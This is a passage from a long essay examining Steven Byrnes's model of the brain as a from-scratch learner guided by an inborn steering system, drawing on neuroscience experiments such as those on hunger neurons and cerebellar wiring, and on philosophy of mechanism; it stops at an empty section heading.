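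Byrnes's answer is that in some places random wiring makes a head start impossible. This is his second structural argument, and it concerns pattern separation, a process in which a large number of small neurons, the granule cells, each combine a few incoming signals. The result is a much larger set of signals, in which situations that looked alike at the input activate different cells. With enough granule cells, some combinations will be useful by luck, and the next stage can learn to rely on those. Byrnes thinks evolution may have settled on this because brains can easily adjust one layer of synapses in response to an error. Sending errors back through several layers, as artificial networks do, is harder for real neurons. (Jan thinks some recent proposals for how neurons might do it are quite convincing.)

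In a simplified form, the whole arrangement computes

y = θ · g(Rx)

where R is the random mixing, g is the response of the granule cells, and θ is the set of adjustable weights in the next stage. Which values of θ are useful depends on R. If R differs from one animal to the next, no inborn θ(0) will suit them all, however strongly natural selection favours one. This is a better argument than uniformity because it bears directly on the starting weights.

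It depends on R being random, at least within each small neighbourhood. Byrnes gives three reasons to think so: random mixing would work well, genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in the equivalent part of their brains, and the human genome is too small to list the connections. We can check the last reason with arithmetic. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells. Assume each takes 4 inputs from 100 nearby candidates. Specifying one of 100 candidates takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits.

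genome: 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides × 2 bits each = 6 × 10⁹ bits
one granule cell: 4 × 6.64 ≈ 26.6 bits
all granule cells: 5 × 10¹⁰ × 26.6 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹² bits

The list would need about 1.3 trillion bits, or 220 times the capacity of the whole genome. (Since the order of the four inputs doesn't matter, a cleverer code could manage with 1.1 trillion.)

The figure of four inputs is well supported. Han, Meral and Lichtman (2026), in *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells*, traced 53 granule cells in a mouse and found an average of 4.00 inputs each. The figure of 100 candidates is less certain. Cayco-Gajic, Clopath and Silver (2017), in *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation*, used measured densities to build a model of this tissue, with about 180 input terminals in a ball 80 micrometres across. The longest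 connection that Han and colleagues measured was 40 micrometres, the radius of that ball, so 180 is a high estimate of how many terminals one cell could connect to. At the average length, 17.6 micrometres, only about 15 terminals would be within reach. Even with 15 candidates, listing the connections would take about 780 billion bits, 130 times the genome, so the conclusion hardly depends on the number of candidates assumed.

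The mismatch is far worse for the brain as a whole. Zador estimates that a list of all 10¹⁴ connections would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Only very small nervous systems have wiring that a genome could list in full. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and its genome could store their complete wiring many times over.

This rules out a neuron-by-neuron list, but it does not show that the wiring is random. The genome can instead specify a short rule that determines any number of connections. Zador's example is "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which produces a grid of unlimited size without any randomness.

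Randomly wired networks can also have inborn functions. *Structural and functional properties of a probabilistic model of neuronal connectivity* describes a model of the tadpole's spinal cord that draws individual connections at random from fixed probabilities. The resulting networks differ in detail but reliably produce swimming. Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2021), in *Structure induces computational function in networks with diverse types of spiking neurons*, show that a similar method works for more general computations. They specify only how likely a neuron of one type is to connect to a neuron of another type at a given distance, and the networks can compute without any learning if there are enough types. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) builds on this approach and treats a genome as the source of a range of possible wiring diagrams.

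In these models, each connection goes at random to one of several more or less interchangeable cells, so it doesn't matter which cell gets it. Byrnes's argument works only if the randomly chosen inputs carry different information, so that the next stage's input is unpredictable. That is plausible for the cerebellum, where granule cells combine signals from many parts of the brain.

Even there, the mixing is not completely random. Han and colleagues found that pairs of granule cells shared inputs less often than they would if each cell connected at random to the terminals within reach. Of the 53 cells, 11 favoured one chemical class of input, 2 favoured the other, and 40 had no clear preference. An earlier study of a different part of the cerebellum had found more sharing than expected by chance, so the pattern may vary by region. The mouse was an adult, and the selectivity may have come from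 the pruning of connections as it grew. None of this gives the next stage a predictable input from any particular granule cell, which an inborn θ(0) would need. Byrnes also never said that every input was equally likely to reach every cell.

The argument is weaker for the cortex, where many areas, but not all, have granule cells in their main input layer. Jan, who was willing to accept the argument for the cerebellum and the fly, pointed out that the sensory and motor areas of the cortex contain orderly maps, in which neighbouring cells respond to similar things. A neuron that picks its inputs at random from one neighbourhood will therefore receive similar signals whichever cells it picks, and evolution could exploit that. Jan added that the connections from the input layer to the layers above are not random anyway. Byrnes could say that learning made them non-random, but then random wiring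 is no longer independent evidence that the cortex learns from scratch. Experiments on animals with no visual experience are needed to settle the question.

### When does a brain start?

Jan's more basic objection was to t = 0, the moment when a network's weights have been set and training has not yet begun. A programmer knows when this moment comes in a network, but Jan asked when it comes in a brain, and listed candidates ranging from the formation of the neural tube in the embryo, through the first synapses and birth, to "After college graduation?" In Jan's view, setting up the brain and refining it happen at the same time, and people can assign a given change to either category as they please.

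Jan's later post *the brain that builds itself* explains the biology behind this. In AI, the model is separate from the optimiser that changes it. In a developing brain, the circuit produces activity, the activity adds and removes synapses, and the altered circuit produces different activity. Jan and colleagues simulated a growing neuron that at first connects to any partner it meets. Later its synapses compete, and it loses those that fire out of step with their neighbours. The neuron ends up with orderly connections without switching from one process to another at any point.

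Byrnes replied with a test. Suppose someone eventually writes code that does the same useful computations as the neocortex, for the same reasons. If that code might look like a learning-from-scratch algorithm, his claim holds, regardless of what the embryo was doing at any particular moment.

Jan largely accepted this, and agreed that a program that learned from scratch could end up in much the same functional state as a brain. Jan thought the shortcuts evolution put into the cortex were probably not strictly necessary, though they might include quirks the program would lack. Jan also retreated from an earlier claim that learning from scratch is computationally intractable, after Byrnes mentioned that he had run a randomly initialised convolutional network on his laptop. Jan still had a practical worry that an animal may need a head start, because it has a great deal to learn and little time.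 As an example, Jan said engineers had turned to convolutional networks because networks with fewer built-in assumptions learned images too slowly. Byrnes replied that this example supported his own view, since those engineers had swapped one from-scratch learner for another with better biases.

He also made the test stricter. Besides reaching the same result as the neocortex, the code would have to learn from as little data and make the same kinds of mistakes in the same situations.

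Jan then raised the best objection in the exchange, which was that a learning rule can move inborn information into the weights very quickly. Inborn information can be in the learning rule, the architecture or the starting weights, θ(0), and Byrnes is free to assume that none of it is in the weights. But the rule's first step might set every weight to its adult value. Such a system would satisfy the definition at t = 0 and be fully competent at t = 1, so Jan could not see what Byrnes gained by keeping inborn information out of θ(0).

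Jan's other point was that Byrnes was arguing like a cognitive scientist, who proposes an abstract system, shows that it can do what a mind does, and then identifies its components with parts of the brain. Jan thought Byrnes had skipped part of this process. Jan was willing to put all the inborn information into the rule and the architecture in a cognitive model, but was not convinced that this is where it is in the brain.

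Byrnes's test answers the question about timing, because code has a definite starting state and nobody has to find one in an embryo. But the claim is still about a place, and so not purely algorithmic, because the test requires the code to match the neocortex. The test also depends on what "for the same reasons" covers. If the phrase covers only how an adult cortex computes, the test is too easy, because a from-scratch program might copy the end result of a process that was nothing like learning from scratch. If it also covers how the cortex came to compute that way, the code has to match the cortex's development too. Jan was right that an abstract design can't settle whether it does, because that is a question about real brains at various ages.

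The first-step case is a counterexample to the definition as worded, but requiring that the weights become useful because of x and s fixes it. If the region's inputs and training signals carried no information about the animal's body or surroundings, a true learner would stay useless. Jan's one-step rule would still produce an adult brain, which shows that it installs content rather than learning it.

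The genome is also too small for the extreme version to be possible, unless adult weights are extraordinarily compressible. Storing a single bit for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed a network for playing a simple video game 3,570-fold with almost no loss of initial performance, and *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) also reports heavily compressed weights that performed as well as directly trained ones. So a rule could quickly write in some useful content, such as edge detectors, but it could not write in a child's native language, because the genome has no record of where the child will grow up.

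Activity that the animal generates itself is a harder case for the repaired definition. Before a mammal's eyes open, waves of activity sweep across its retinas, and Byrnes suggests that these may serve as fake visual data for the learner. If evolution shaped the waves to resemble real scenes, x carries inborn information into the weights. The cortex would still count as learning from scratch, because it would be useless without the waves, but part of what it learned would have come from the genome.

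This may not matter much for the argument about the mouse and the overhead shadow. If waves trained a randomly wired cortex, we still couldn't predict which neurons would come to respond to the shape, whereas Jan's one-step rule would determine that for every neuron. There could also be intermediate cases, where the location of these neurons is partly predictable. The architecture alone ensures that the area connected to the eyes will handle vision, and the orderly maps Jan described could narrow the location further.

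## What "steering" asserts

Byrnes assigns a part of the brain to the learner or the steerer according to whether it learns from scratch. But the name "steerer" describes the job of guiding what the learner learns, and *Two subsystems* calls this "but one task" of the Steering Subsystem. An inborn circuit may belong to the steerer without guiding the learner at all, and a circuit that learns from scratch may do a great deal of guiding even though it counts as part of the learner.

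### The steerer's jobs

Some of the steerer's work, such as regulating body temperature, does not depend on the learner. Vomiting requires an animal to contract particular muscles and release particular hormones, and Byrnes thinks the genome supplies the whole routine. He expects evolution to hardwire a reaction if the animal needs it from birth or if a single mistake would be fatal.

The steerer trains the learner mainly through rewards. The reward function expresses innate drives, such as hunger or the urge to avoid pain. Byrnes distinguishes these from explicit goals like getting out of debt, which combine drives with learned concepts. Marblestone's Asterisk essay explains that evolution added rewards for intermediate things such as food, warmth, play and exploration because survival and reproduction come too late to teach a young animal anything. Some of the steerer's signals go only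 to particular areas, and Byrnes thinks that only part of the learner receives the main reward.

Attention is a borderline case. Byrnes cites evidence that the brainstem draws human newborns' attention to faces and perhaps to speech. This affects what a baby learns, but it changes the data that reach the learner (x in the learning equations) rather than the training signal (s).

### What hunger neurons do

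Byrnes's own case study is AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the arcuate nucleus, at the base of the hypothalamus. They are named after agouti-related protein, which they release along with neuropeptide Y (NPY). *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation* describes their main inputs. When an animal goes without food, its blood carries more ghrelin, a hormone that excites the cells, and less leptin and insulin, which inhibit them.

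These cells plainly control several of the body's responses directly, without the animal having to learn anything. According to the same paper, artificially activating them makes an animal burn less energy. Hunger also dulls the pain of inflammation, and *Sex differences in the role of parabrachial in nociception and pain* attributes this to NPY, probably acting in a relay station of the brainstem. *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states* (Graebner, Iyer and Carter, 2015) suggests that hunger cells may also suppress growth and fertility.

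Eating is harder to classify. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) used light to activate the AgRP neurons of well-fed mice for an hour and provided food only after turning the light off. The mice ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight. Even one minute of stimulation raised their intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. The team waited to provide food because a hungry mouse's AgRP neurons naturally fall quiet within seconds when it sees or smells food, often before the first bite. The experiment shows that the neurons' earlier activity can still drive the meal.

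Every mouse responded on its first trial, so none had to learn what the stimulation meant. Chen and colleagues are right in this sense to conclude that the effect needs no learning, but the learner may still have been involved. In another test, mice that had already learned to press a lever for pellets pressed it 223 times on average after the stimulation, compared with 28 presses on a lever that did nothing. Hunger had made them perform an action they already knew, so the behavior was not a reflex and required no new learning.

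Hunger can also serve as information. The paper on ghrelin mentions an experiment in which mice had learned that a sequence of actions earned food only when they were hungry. Activating their AgRP neurons when they were well fed made them carry out the sequence. Here the signal from these hypothalamic neurons was part of the learner's input.

The evidence that these neurons train the learner comes from changes in what mice prefer. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015), mice avoided having their AgRP neurons activated, and they came to prefer flavours and places that the experimenters had paired with silencing those neurons. On this account, hunger is unpleasant and a mouse learns to like whatever relieves it. Medical Xpress' *Scientists discover how hunger boosts learning about food in mice* (2021) reports a later study, which similarly concluded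 that the fall in AgRP activity when a food cue appears acts as a reward and strengthens learning. Lowell, one of the researchers, thought this might explain why dieting is so difficult, since dieters never get that relief.

Work by Chen and colleagues seems to point the other way. Their mice would not press a lever to turn their AgRP neurons off, but would press one to turn them on, though only if they had first used the lever with food available. The team also let mice choose between calorie-free strawberry and orange gels. After four days on which stimulation came before the less popular flavour, the mice preferred that flavour.

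Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, reconcile the two results by measuring dopamine, a chemical that carries signals from the midbrain to the striatum and elsewhere. Some of the cells that release it respond much like a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the one it expected. Activating AgRP neurons did not by itself raise the average level of dopamine. It did roughly halve the rate of inhibitory signals reaching the dopamine cells, which then responded more strongly to food and more weakly to cocaine. The dopamine response to an unfamiliar chocolate-flavoured pellet was modest at first and grew once the mice had experience with it. So hunger can be unpleasant in itself and still make food more rewarding.

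In these experiments, dopamine prepared the mice for future meals and also helped control the meal in progress. When Bacharach and colleagues silenced the dopamine cells for the first five minutes after food arrived, the mice ate less over the next half hour. Silencing the cells between minutes 10 and 15 made no difference. When the researchers silenced the cells only as a mouse approached the food, the mice approached just as often but ate less. Computational theories treat this signal as a lesson, but the same group of cells can both teach and control, so it is safer to sort effects into those two categories than to sort cells.

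### Two criteria, four cases

Whether a function is inborn and whether it teaches are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations. "Inborn" here means that the function is not learned from scratch, although experience may still adjust it.

| | Trains the learner | Does not train the learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inborn | Relief when the hunger neurons fall quiet | Goosebumps, vomiting, reduced pain during hunger |
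| Learned from scratch | A songbird's judgement of how well it has copied its tutor | A mouse's memory of the way to its shelter |

Some inborn reactions, such as goosebumps, don't teach the learner, so the name "Steering Subsystem" is not a definition. Byrnes never claims that everything inborn teaches or that everything learned is only taught. Learned functions that teach are harder to fit into the two-part model, because they give the learner part of the steerer's main job.

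That combination is common in machine learning. In Q-learning, the target for each correction combines the latest reward with the program's estimate of future rewards. Programmers write the reward rule, but the program learns the estimate, so it trains partly on its own predictions. Byrnes proposes that the brain does something similar, using circuits he calls Thought Assessors.

### How a Thought Assessor works

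A Thought Assessor is a group of cells in the learner, probably in the extended striatum, that predicts one signal in the steerer. One example is the group of cells that learns to predict a flinch at the mention of a spider. Byrnes also illustrates the mechanism with digestive enzymes, which the body should start to make shortly before food arrives.

1. The Assessor receives signals from the cortex about what the person is seeing, doing and planning. Its weights have no useful values yet, so its output, a request for enzymes, is noise.
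2. The person starts to eat. The steerer detects food in the mouth and a shortage of enzymes, so it ignores the Assessor and orders more. Byrnes calls this an override.
3. The override also supplies the answer that the Assessor should have given a fraction of a second earlier. The difference is an error, and it changes the weights. Inputs that would have helped the prediction gain influence, and irrelevant ones lose it.
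4. On later occasions, the plan to have lunch is enough to produce the request. The steerer has no evidence against it and passes it on, so the enzymes are ready in time.
5. If the requests continue for a long time and no food comes, the steerer overrides the Assessor again, this time to stop production. That error weakens the prediction.

The steerer can make these corrections without any concept of lunch, because it only needs to recognise the right answer in hindsight.

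In symbols, let a(t) be the Assessor's output, h(t) the steerer's own verdict, and z(t) the signal that takes effect:

z(t) = h(t) during an override, and a(t) the rest of the time
error = z(t + δ) − a(t)

Byrnes uses 0.3 seconds as an example of the delay δ. While the steerer accepts the Assessor's output and the situation stays the same, the error is zero and the weights do not change. If the situation changes but the steerer does not override the output, the error is a(t + δ) − a(t). The Assessor's newer guess then corrects its older one, much as Q-learning uses a later estimate to improve an earlier one.

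One Assessor has a special role because it predicts valence, roughly how good or bad the steerer will rate the present thought or plan. Suppose someone who is cold goes upstairs for a sweater. For the thirty seconds before the sweater warms them, the steerer has no direct evidence that the climb is worthwhile. According to Byrnes, the steerer uses the Assessor's favourable prediction during that time, which keeps the person walking. The learned prediction has become part of the steerer's own evaluation, which affects what the rest of the learner does and learns.

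Marblestone reports that Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of Assessors, for everything from goosebumps to crying. As supporting evidence, he points to the fruit fly, which has about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, each sending signals to its own compartments of the fly's main learning centre, the mushroom body. This suggests that brains can run many training signals in parallel, but it does not show that the predictors send their output back to inborn circuits. The AgRP neurons are better evidence of that, because their activity drops in response to cues that an animal has learned to associate with food. Learned information must therefore reach them somehow, although some of the learning may take place in the hypothalamus. Neither finding establishes the full loop, which alternates between accepting a prediction and overriding it.

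### A songbird that learns its own standard

The bird that Byrnes imagined had an inborn standard for judging songs. Many real songbirds have to learn the standard too. As Marblestone describes it, a young bird listens to an older tutor, stores a memory of the song, and then practises thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons signal whether each note comes closer to the remembered song or moves further from it. A simplified version of the reward is

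r = −d(note, T)

where T is the remembered song, or template, at that point and d measures how far the bird's note is from it. The error signals are strong when the bird practises alone. When it sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress them and the song stays as it is.

The template T is learned, since a bird with a different tutor would have a different template. The signal is a training signal because it shapes the song, so the evaluation belongs in the learned and teaching category. Something inborn still makes the bird store this kind of sound, reward itself for matching it, and stop correcting itself in front of a mate. The genome may make the bird copy its elders without specifying any song.

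Marblestone interprets the bird's evaluator as something like a Thought Assessor, but the fit is loose. An Assessor learns by predicting a signal that the steerer later produces, and it is unclear what that signal would be in the bird. If the hypothalamus or brainstem reacted in some special way to the tutor's song, an Assessor could learn to predict that reaction and later respond to the bird's own good notes. But a simpler arrangement would also work, in which the forebrain records the tutor and compares each new note with the recording. The steerer might then only control when the forebrain records and compares.

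### Where curiosity comes from

Byrnes lists curiosity among the things a steerer probably has to provide for a learner to become generally intelligent. An experienced inventor may look for surprises because doing so has helped before, but a learner has no such experience at first. Researchers had this difficulty with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which programs eventually won with the help of a reward for curiosity. Byrnes doubts that curiosity is enough without some direction, since a learner might spend forever finding patterns in the shapes of clouds.

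A commenter under *Two subsystems* asked why this drive should belong to the hypothalamus and brainstem. Perhaps it arises from how the telencephalon, or forebrain, is organised, for example as a motivation to reduce errors in the cortex's predictions.

Byrnes considers it uncontroversial that a cortex may use its prediction errors to adjust its weights. He first separated this from wanting to reduce those errors, which affects decisions. He was unsure whether people have that motivation. They dislike being confused, but they also seek novelty and rarely choose to spend all day in a dark room, where there would be little to mispredict.

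He agreed that signals from the forebrain feed into the brainstem's calculation of reward. Some circuit must determine which forebrain activity counts as rewarding. He wrote that if the important step is a connection from a point in the forebrain to a point in the brainstem, it is "a little bit arbitrary" which side we assign it to. In the examples he had seen, it made more sense to group the circuit with the brainstem and hypothalamus.

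This is a reasonable way to draw the border, but if the border is partly a matter of convenience, then "all rewards come from the steerer" is partly true by convention. The commenter's version would be a real exception if the forebrain both measured its errors and turned them into a reward, because an inborn rule that teaches would then lie inside the learner. This might even be compatible with learning from scratch. An untrained predictor is wrong about nearly everything, so its errors become a useful guide to what is worth exploring only after it has learned to predict some things.

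### A regress that has to end somewhere

If learned circuits can supply training signals, something must have trained those circuits. Q-learning shows why this cannot continue indefinitely. Replacing each later estimate with its own target, along the path the program expects to follow, gives

Q(s₀, a₀) ≈ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ)

Since γ, the discount on later rewards, is less than 1, the learned term at the end counts for less as n grows, until only the rewards remain. If every reward were zero, the correct value of every action would also be zero, and the program would have no basis for choosing between them. Similarly, a Thought Assessor that the steerer never overrode could become self-consistent, but nothing would connect its output to food, warmth or danger.

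So some standard must exist before learning starts. That is a much weaker conclusion than Byrnes's claim that a separate part of the brain, which does not itself learn from scratch, does the teaching. The inborn standard could be a reward circuit in the hypothalamus, as the AgRP experiments suggest for hunger. It could also be a rule in the wiring of the forebrain, as the commenter suggested for curiosity, or the learning rule itself. A network that predicts its next sensory input needs no teacher, because it gets its error by comparing its prediction with the input that arrives, although this alone would give it knowledge of the world but no preferences about it. Nearly everyone who thinks animals learn could accept some inborn standard, including people who reject the two-part model.

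Byrnes argues that the steerer needs its own senses because the genome cannot encode in advance which cortical neurons will represent what. This is also a reason to keep the teacher separate. The argument works well for drives about particular things in the world, such as hawks or ripe fruit, but not for curiosity, because a circuit can measure the size of a prediction error without any information about what was predicted. The genome could build that circuit into a cortex that learned everything else.

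## Three readings of the split: task, algorithm and place

A cortex with a built-in curiosity circuit would not fit Byrnes's map of the brain. But the animal would still have an inborn standard and a procedure that learned nearly everything else from scratch. Whether the circuit counts against the two-part model depends on whether the model is about the brain's jobs, procedures or regions.

### What each reading requires

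On the task reading, a brain has two jobs. It acquires knowledge and skills during life, and it judges how things are going for the animal so that the learning serves the animal's needs. A plausible answer to Marr's question of why a brain should have both jobs is that evolution can anticipate that a mouse will need food and will have predators, but not where the food will be. The task reading is true if animals have some standard of good and bad, and if that standard can change without changing how they learn. Since some standard has to exist before learning starts, this reading is easy to accept, and it rules out little.

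On the algorithmic reading, the brain runs two kinds of procedure, and a limited set of signals passes between them. The learner is the one already described, with output y, weights θ and training signal s. The steerer computes

(s, m) = g(e, y, v)

Here e is what the steerer's own senses detect, v is its state variables, such as how well fed the animal is, and m is the commands it sends directly to the body. The signal s now includes control signals as well as rewards and errors. The genome supplies a working g, but the starting weights θ(0) are useless. The steerer receives the learner's output y but has no access to the weights.

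Few people would deny that brains contain some circuits of each kind. The claim is substantial if it means that the two procedures and their signals account for nearly everything useful a brain does. The clearest counterexample would then be a pretrained learner, a large circuit that is useful before it has learned anything and still learns as freely as a cortex does. The reading would also fail if inborn circuits relied on particular learned weights, because the signals would no longer be the only link between the two kinds of circuit.

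On the anatomical reading, each kind of procedure runs in its own set of regions. The weak version is that there is some correct list of which regions run which procedure. Byrnes makes the stronger claim that he knows roughly what is on the list. Substantial inborn abilities in the cerebellum would refute his list but not the weak version, which is false only if no list works. Both versions require that anatomists can recognise the regions without first finding out which procedure runs there. Otherwise "the learning region" could mean any scattered collection of cells that happen to learn, and the anatomical reading would add almost nothing to the algorithmic one.

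### A mixed brain and a twin brain

A hypothetical mouse could have inborn and learning neurons side by side in every cubic millimetre of its brain. As the brain develops, the inborn neurons connect to their partners by chemical labels, whatever their position. These labels link neurons that detect an expanding dark disc to neurons that make the mouse run. The learning neurons start with useless weights, receive reward and error signals from the inborn neurons, and gradually store the layout of the mouse's surroundings. This mixed brain does both jobs and runs both kinds of procedure, with the same signals between them as in Byrnes's model. But a surgeon could not remove the learner and leave the steerer, so the anatomical reading is false of this brain.

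Byrnes argues in *Two subsystems* that an inborn reaction needs its own detector. This argument holds wherever the detector's cells are, so it is compatible with the mixed brain. Byrnes also has some evidence that real brains keep these detectors physically separate from the learner. Taste signals reach the gustatory cortex and also a cell group in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. Smell signals reach the cortex and amygdala, and apparently also reach the steerer by a separate, obscure pathway. In fruit flies, smell signals go both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to the lateral horn, which Byrnes treats as part of the fly's steerer.

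A hypothetical mouse has two anatomically distinct brain regions, one at the front and one at the back. Both start with useless weights and change them by the same rule. The back region receives signals from the gut and skin, and is trained by a single inborn signal, a rise in blood sugar. After some weeks it can predict from many bodily cues what will do the mouse good. Its predictions then serve as rewards for the front region, which handles sight, hearing and movement. Damage to the back region would leave the mouse capable but without wants, while damage to the front would leave it hungry but unable to find food. The regions therefore have different jobs, but apart from the blood-sugar signal they use the same kind of procedure, so the algorithmic reading is false of this brain.

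*Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) describes a computer program by Jacobs, Jordan and Barto that resembles part of the twin brain. It contained three networks and a fourth that chose between them, and its task was to report either the identity or the location of a letter. During training, the program came to use one network for identity and another for location, although nobody had assigned them those tasks. Specialisation in a brain region therefore does not prove that the region's function is inborn.

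The two imagined brains help to establish which claims imply which:

regions sorted by procedure ⇒ two kinds of procedure ⇒ two jobs

Sorting brain regions by procedure requires at least two kinds of procedure. Two kinds of procedure amount to two jobs only if training signals pass between them. For example, a brain with inborn reflexes and a learner that only predicted its next sensations would have both kinds, but no part of it would judge how well the animal was doing.

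Neither implication holds in reverse, because the mixed brain has the procedures without the regions, and the twin brain has the jobs without the procedures. Evidence against the claim about regions therefore doesn't refute the claim about procedures, but evidence that refutes the claim about procedures also refutes the claim about regions. The observation that the brain has two visibly different sets of regions doesn't by itself imply anything about procedures or jobs.

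### Functions without a fixed address

Psychologists had to make a similar distinction in their dispute over mental modules. A functional module is a mechanism with a specialised job, and an anatomical module is a distinct piece of tissue. Barrett and Kurzban relied on this difference in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006) to defend evolutionary psychology, and the philosopher Vincent Bergeron addressed it in 2007. Barrett and Kurzban argue that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms but take no position on where these are. They compare the brain to a stereo, in which each wire has a particular function but the wires cross and overlap, so cutting out a three-inch square would probably damage several functions at once. They therefore reject the demand for evidence of location made by two critics, Panksepp and Panksepp, who had called claims of evolved cortical modules insubstantial without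 it.

A function can also move to a different part of the brain. In blind people, tissue that normally processes vision can take part in reading by touch. Critics have cited this as evidence against modules, but Barrett and Kurzban reply that a mechanism remains specialised wherever it develops. The finding also fits Byrnes's expectation that the content of a cortical area depends on its input. Because it is consistent with both a general learner and specialised mechanisms that can develop in different places, we cannot use it to choose between them.

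Barrett and Kurzban point out that experiments on location give lopsided evidence. If two tasks activate different areas in a brain scan, there is good reason to think two mechanisms are at work. If they activate the same area, there may still be two mechanisms that are too close together for the scanner to separate. Brain injuries pose the same difficulty. In a double dissociation, one injury impairs ability A but spares B, and another impairs B but spares A. Barrett and Kurzban regard this pattern as strong evidence for separate modules, but its absence as no evidence against them. They note that hitting a computer's motherboard with a hammer would not cleanly separate its functions either. That is fair, but it means that such experiments can do a good deal to support a belief in modules and little to weaken it.

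A double dissociation can reveal a division of labour without showing that the pathways are wholly separate. Bechtel supports this with work by Plaut and colleagues, who produced double dissociations in a single artificial network. He thinks they arise because parts of the network do different work. A double dissociation also doesn't show that two kinds of procedure are involved, because the twin brain would produce a clear one too.

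### Must a procedure come with its parts?

In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson (1993) pair localisation with decomposition, the search for a system's components and their functions. They regard both as useful strategies that can fail, because nature is not always made of separable parts. *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* identifies near decomposability, an idea from Herbert Simon, as the crucial assumption. Roughly, a system is nearly decomposable if there is much more interaction within each part than between parts.

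Byrnes's model depends on this assumption, but the parts do not have to be isolated. The macaque's visual system has 32 areas with roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of the possible number, yet according to Bechtel the areas do different work. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that some explanations in neuroscience violate both decomposition and localisation. If that were true of the exchange between learning and steering, the equations for the two procedures would be a poor description, wherever the border was placed.

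A neat decomposition may also be wrong. Bechtel discusses the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, two weighted arms swing outwards and a linkage begins to close the steam valve. A programmer might have divided the job into measuring the speed, comparing it with a target and calculating a correction, but the device has no parts that correspond to these steps. Byrnes takes "learning algorithm" and "reward function" from machine learning, where programmers write them as separate pieces of code. The brain could achieve much the same result with a different division of labour, so successfully describing its behaviour in these terms would not establish the algorithmic reading.

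Some philosophers would say that the functional readings are incomplete by themselves. Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argue that a functional analysis is a "mechanism sketch", an explanation that leaves out some of the structure and becomes a full mechanistic explanation once researchers fill it in. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a note about the paper, Piccinini concludes that psychology is not autonomous from neuroscience. *Explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* (2020) argues against this, partly because psychologists and neuroscientists use different basic concepts, explain different phenomena and test their models by different methods.

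Psychologists can work out what procedure people use for a task without knowing where in the brain it runs. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, recounts an example from the debate, an experiment by Saul Sternberg. He gave people a short list of numbers, waited, and asked whether a further number had been on the list. They took as long to answer when the number was there as when it was not. If they had stopped searching once they found a match, they would have answered faster when the number was there. Sternberg inferred that they checked the whole list every time.

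Rumana accepts Piccinini and Craver's argument for explanations of a particular event in a particular individual, but concedes that it fails for explanations of general types of behaviour. Byrnes's claims are general, so the argument has limited force against them. Even if it succeeded fully, the missing parts would not have to be regions. A full account of the mixed brain would include every cell and connection, but no border that could be drawn on a map.

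Rumana holds that a functional analysis is a separate kind of explanation only if people can specify the task independently of the mechanism that performs it. This condition is a useful check on the task reading. The claim that the hypothalamus and brainstem steer is empty if "steering" means whatever those regions do, but it can be tested if "steering" means providing a standard that makes learning serve the animal's needs.

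### What Byrnes himself claims

Byrnes names one subsystem after its task, distinguishes the two by their algorithms, and then lists the brain regions in each. He is clearest in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, where he points out that the cortex and the brainstem both process sensory data and control movement. His hypothesis is therefore that "certain types of algorithms are only in certain parts of the brain", rather than a claim about which abilities the brain has. This commits him to the anatomical reading and to the algorithmic reading on which it depends.

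Some of Byrnes's other writing sounds purely functional. In an earlier essay on brain-inspired AGI, he said he meant copying high-level algorithms and data structures, not details such as spiking neurons. He gave the example of a small cluster of neurons in crustaceans whose workings have frustrated researchers for decades, although its function is simply to produce a rhythm. He said he could write a program for that in one line. He made a similar point about glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell. He expects that removing them would disrupt many of the brain's computations, but that if they had never existed, evolution would have found another way to do the same things.

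A commenter said this approach seemed to belong to Marr's computational and algorithmic levels, and asked whether "mind-inspired" would be a better term than "brain-inspired". If so, psychological experiments might reveal a great deal without much neuroscience. Byrnes answered that he combines ideas from every level. For example, he had not been interested in fast approximate methods of Bayesian inference until he learned which part of the brain might use them, how they might work in neurons, and why they had evolved there.

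Byrnes also distrusted psychological data on their own because behaviour combines the effects of learning algorithms, learned content and inborn circuits. He thinks that learned content dominates experiments on adults and inborn behaviour dominates experiments on infants, whereas an AGI designer mainly wants to know about the learning algorithms. If those algorithms have their own brain regions, researchers can study them more directly. The commenter was not persuaded, citing recent psychological studies of planning and inference, and thought researchers could discover many of the biases that guide human learning without studying neurons.

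Byrnes's position is consistent if we distinguish location from physical detail. He can ignore how a synapse changes its strength and still care which regions learn from scratch. He says that the same synaptic mechanism could serve a learning algorithm in one region and a simple state variable in another. When a region's anatomy and algorithm conflict, he classifies it by its algorithm. For example, the olfactory bulb, which receives signals from the nose, develops in the embryo as part of the cortex but reportedly functions as part of the thalamus. Byrnes treats it as an exception.

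Chen and Macosko, two neuroscientists who have adopted the scheme, also define the split by procedure. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), they call it a "fundamental algorithmic division" and write that the best dividing line is "computational rather than phylogenetic", meaning that it does not depend on which parts evolved first. Like Byrnes, they then assign regions to each side as a claim about where the definition applies.

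### How the border moved

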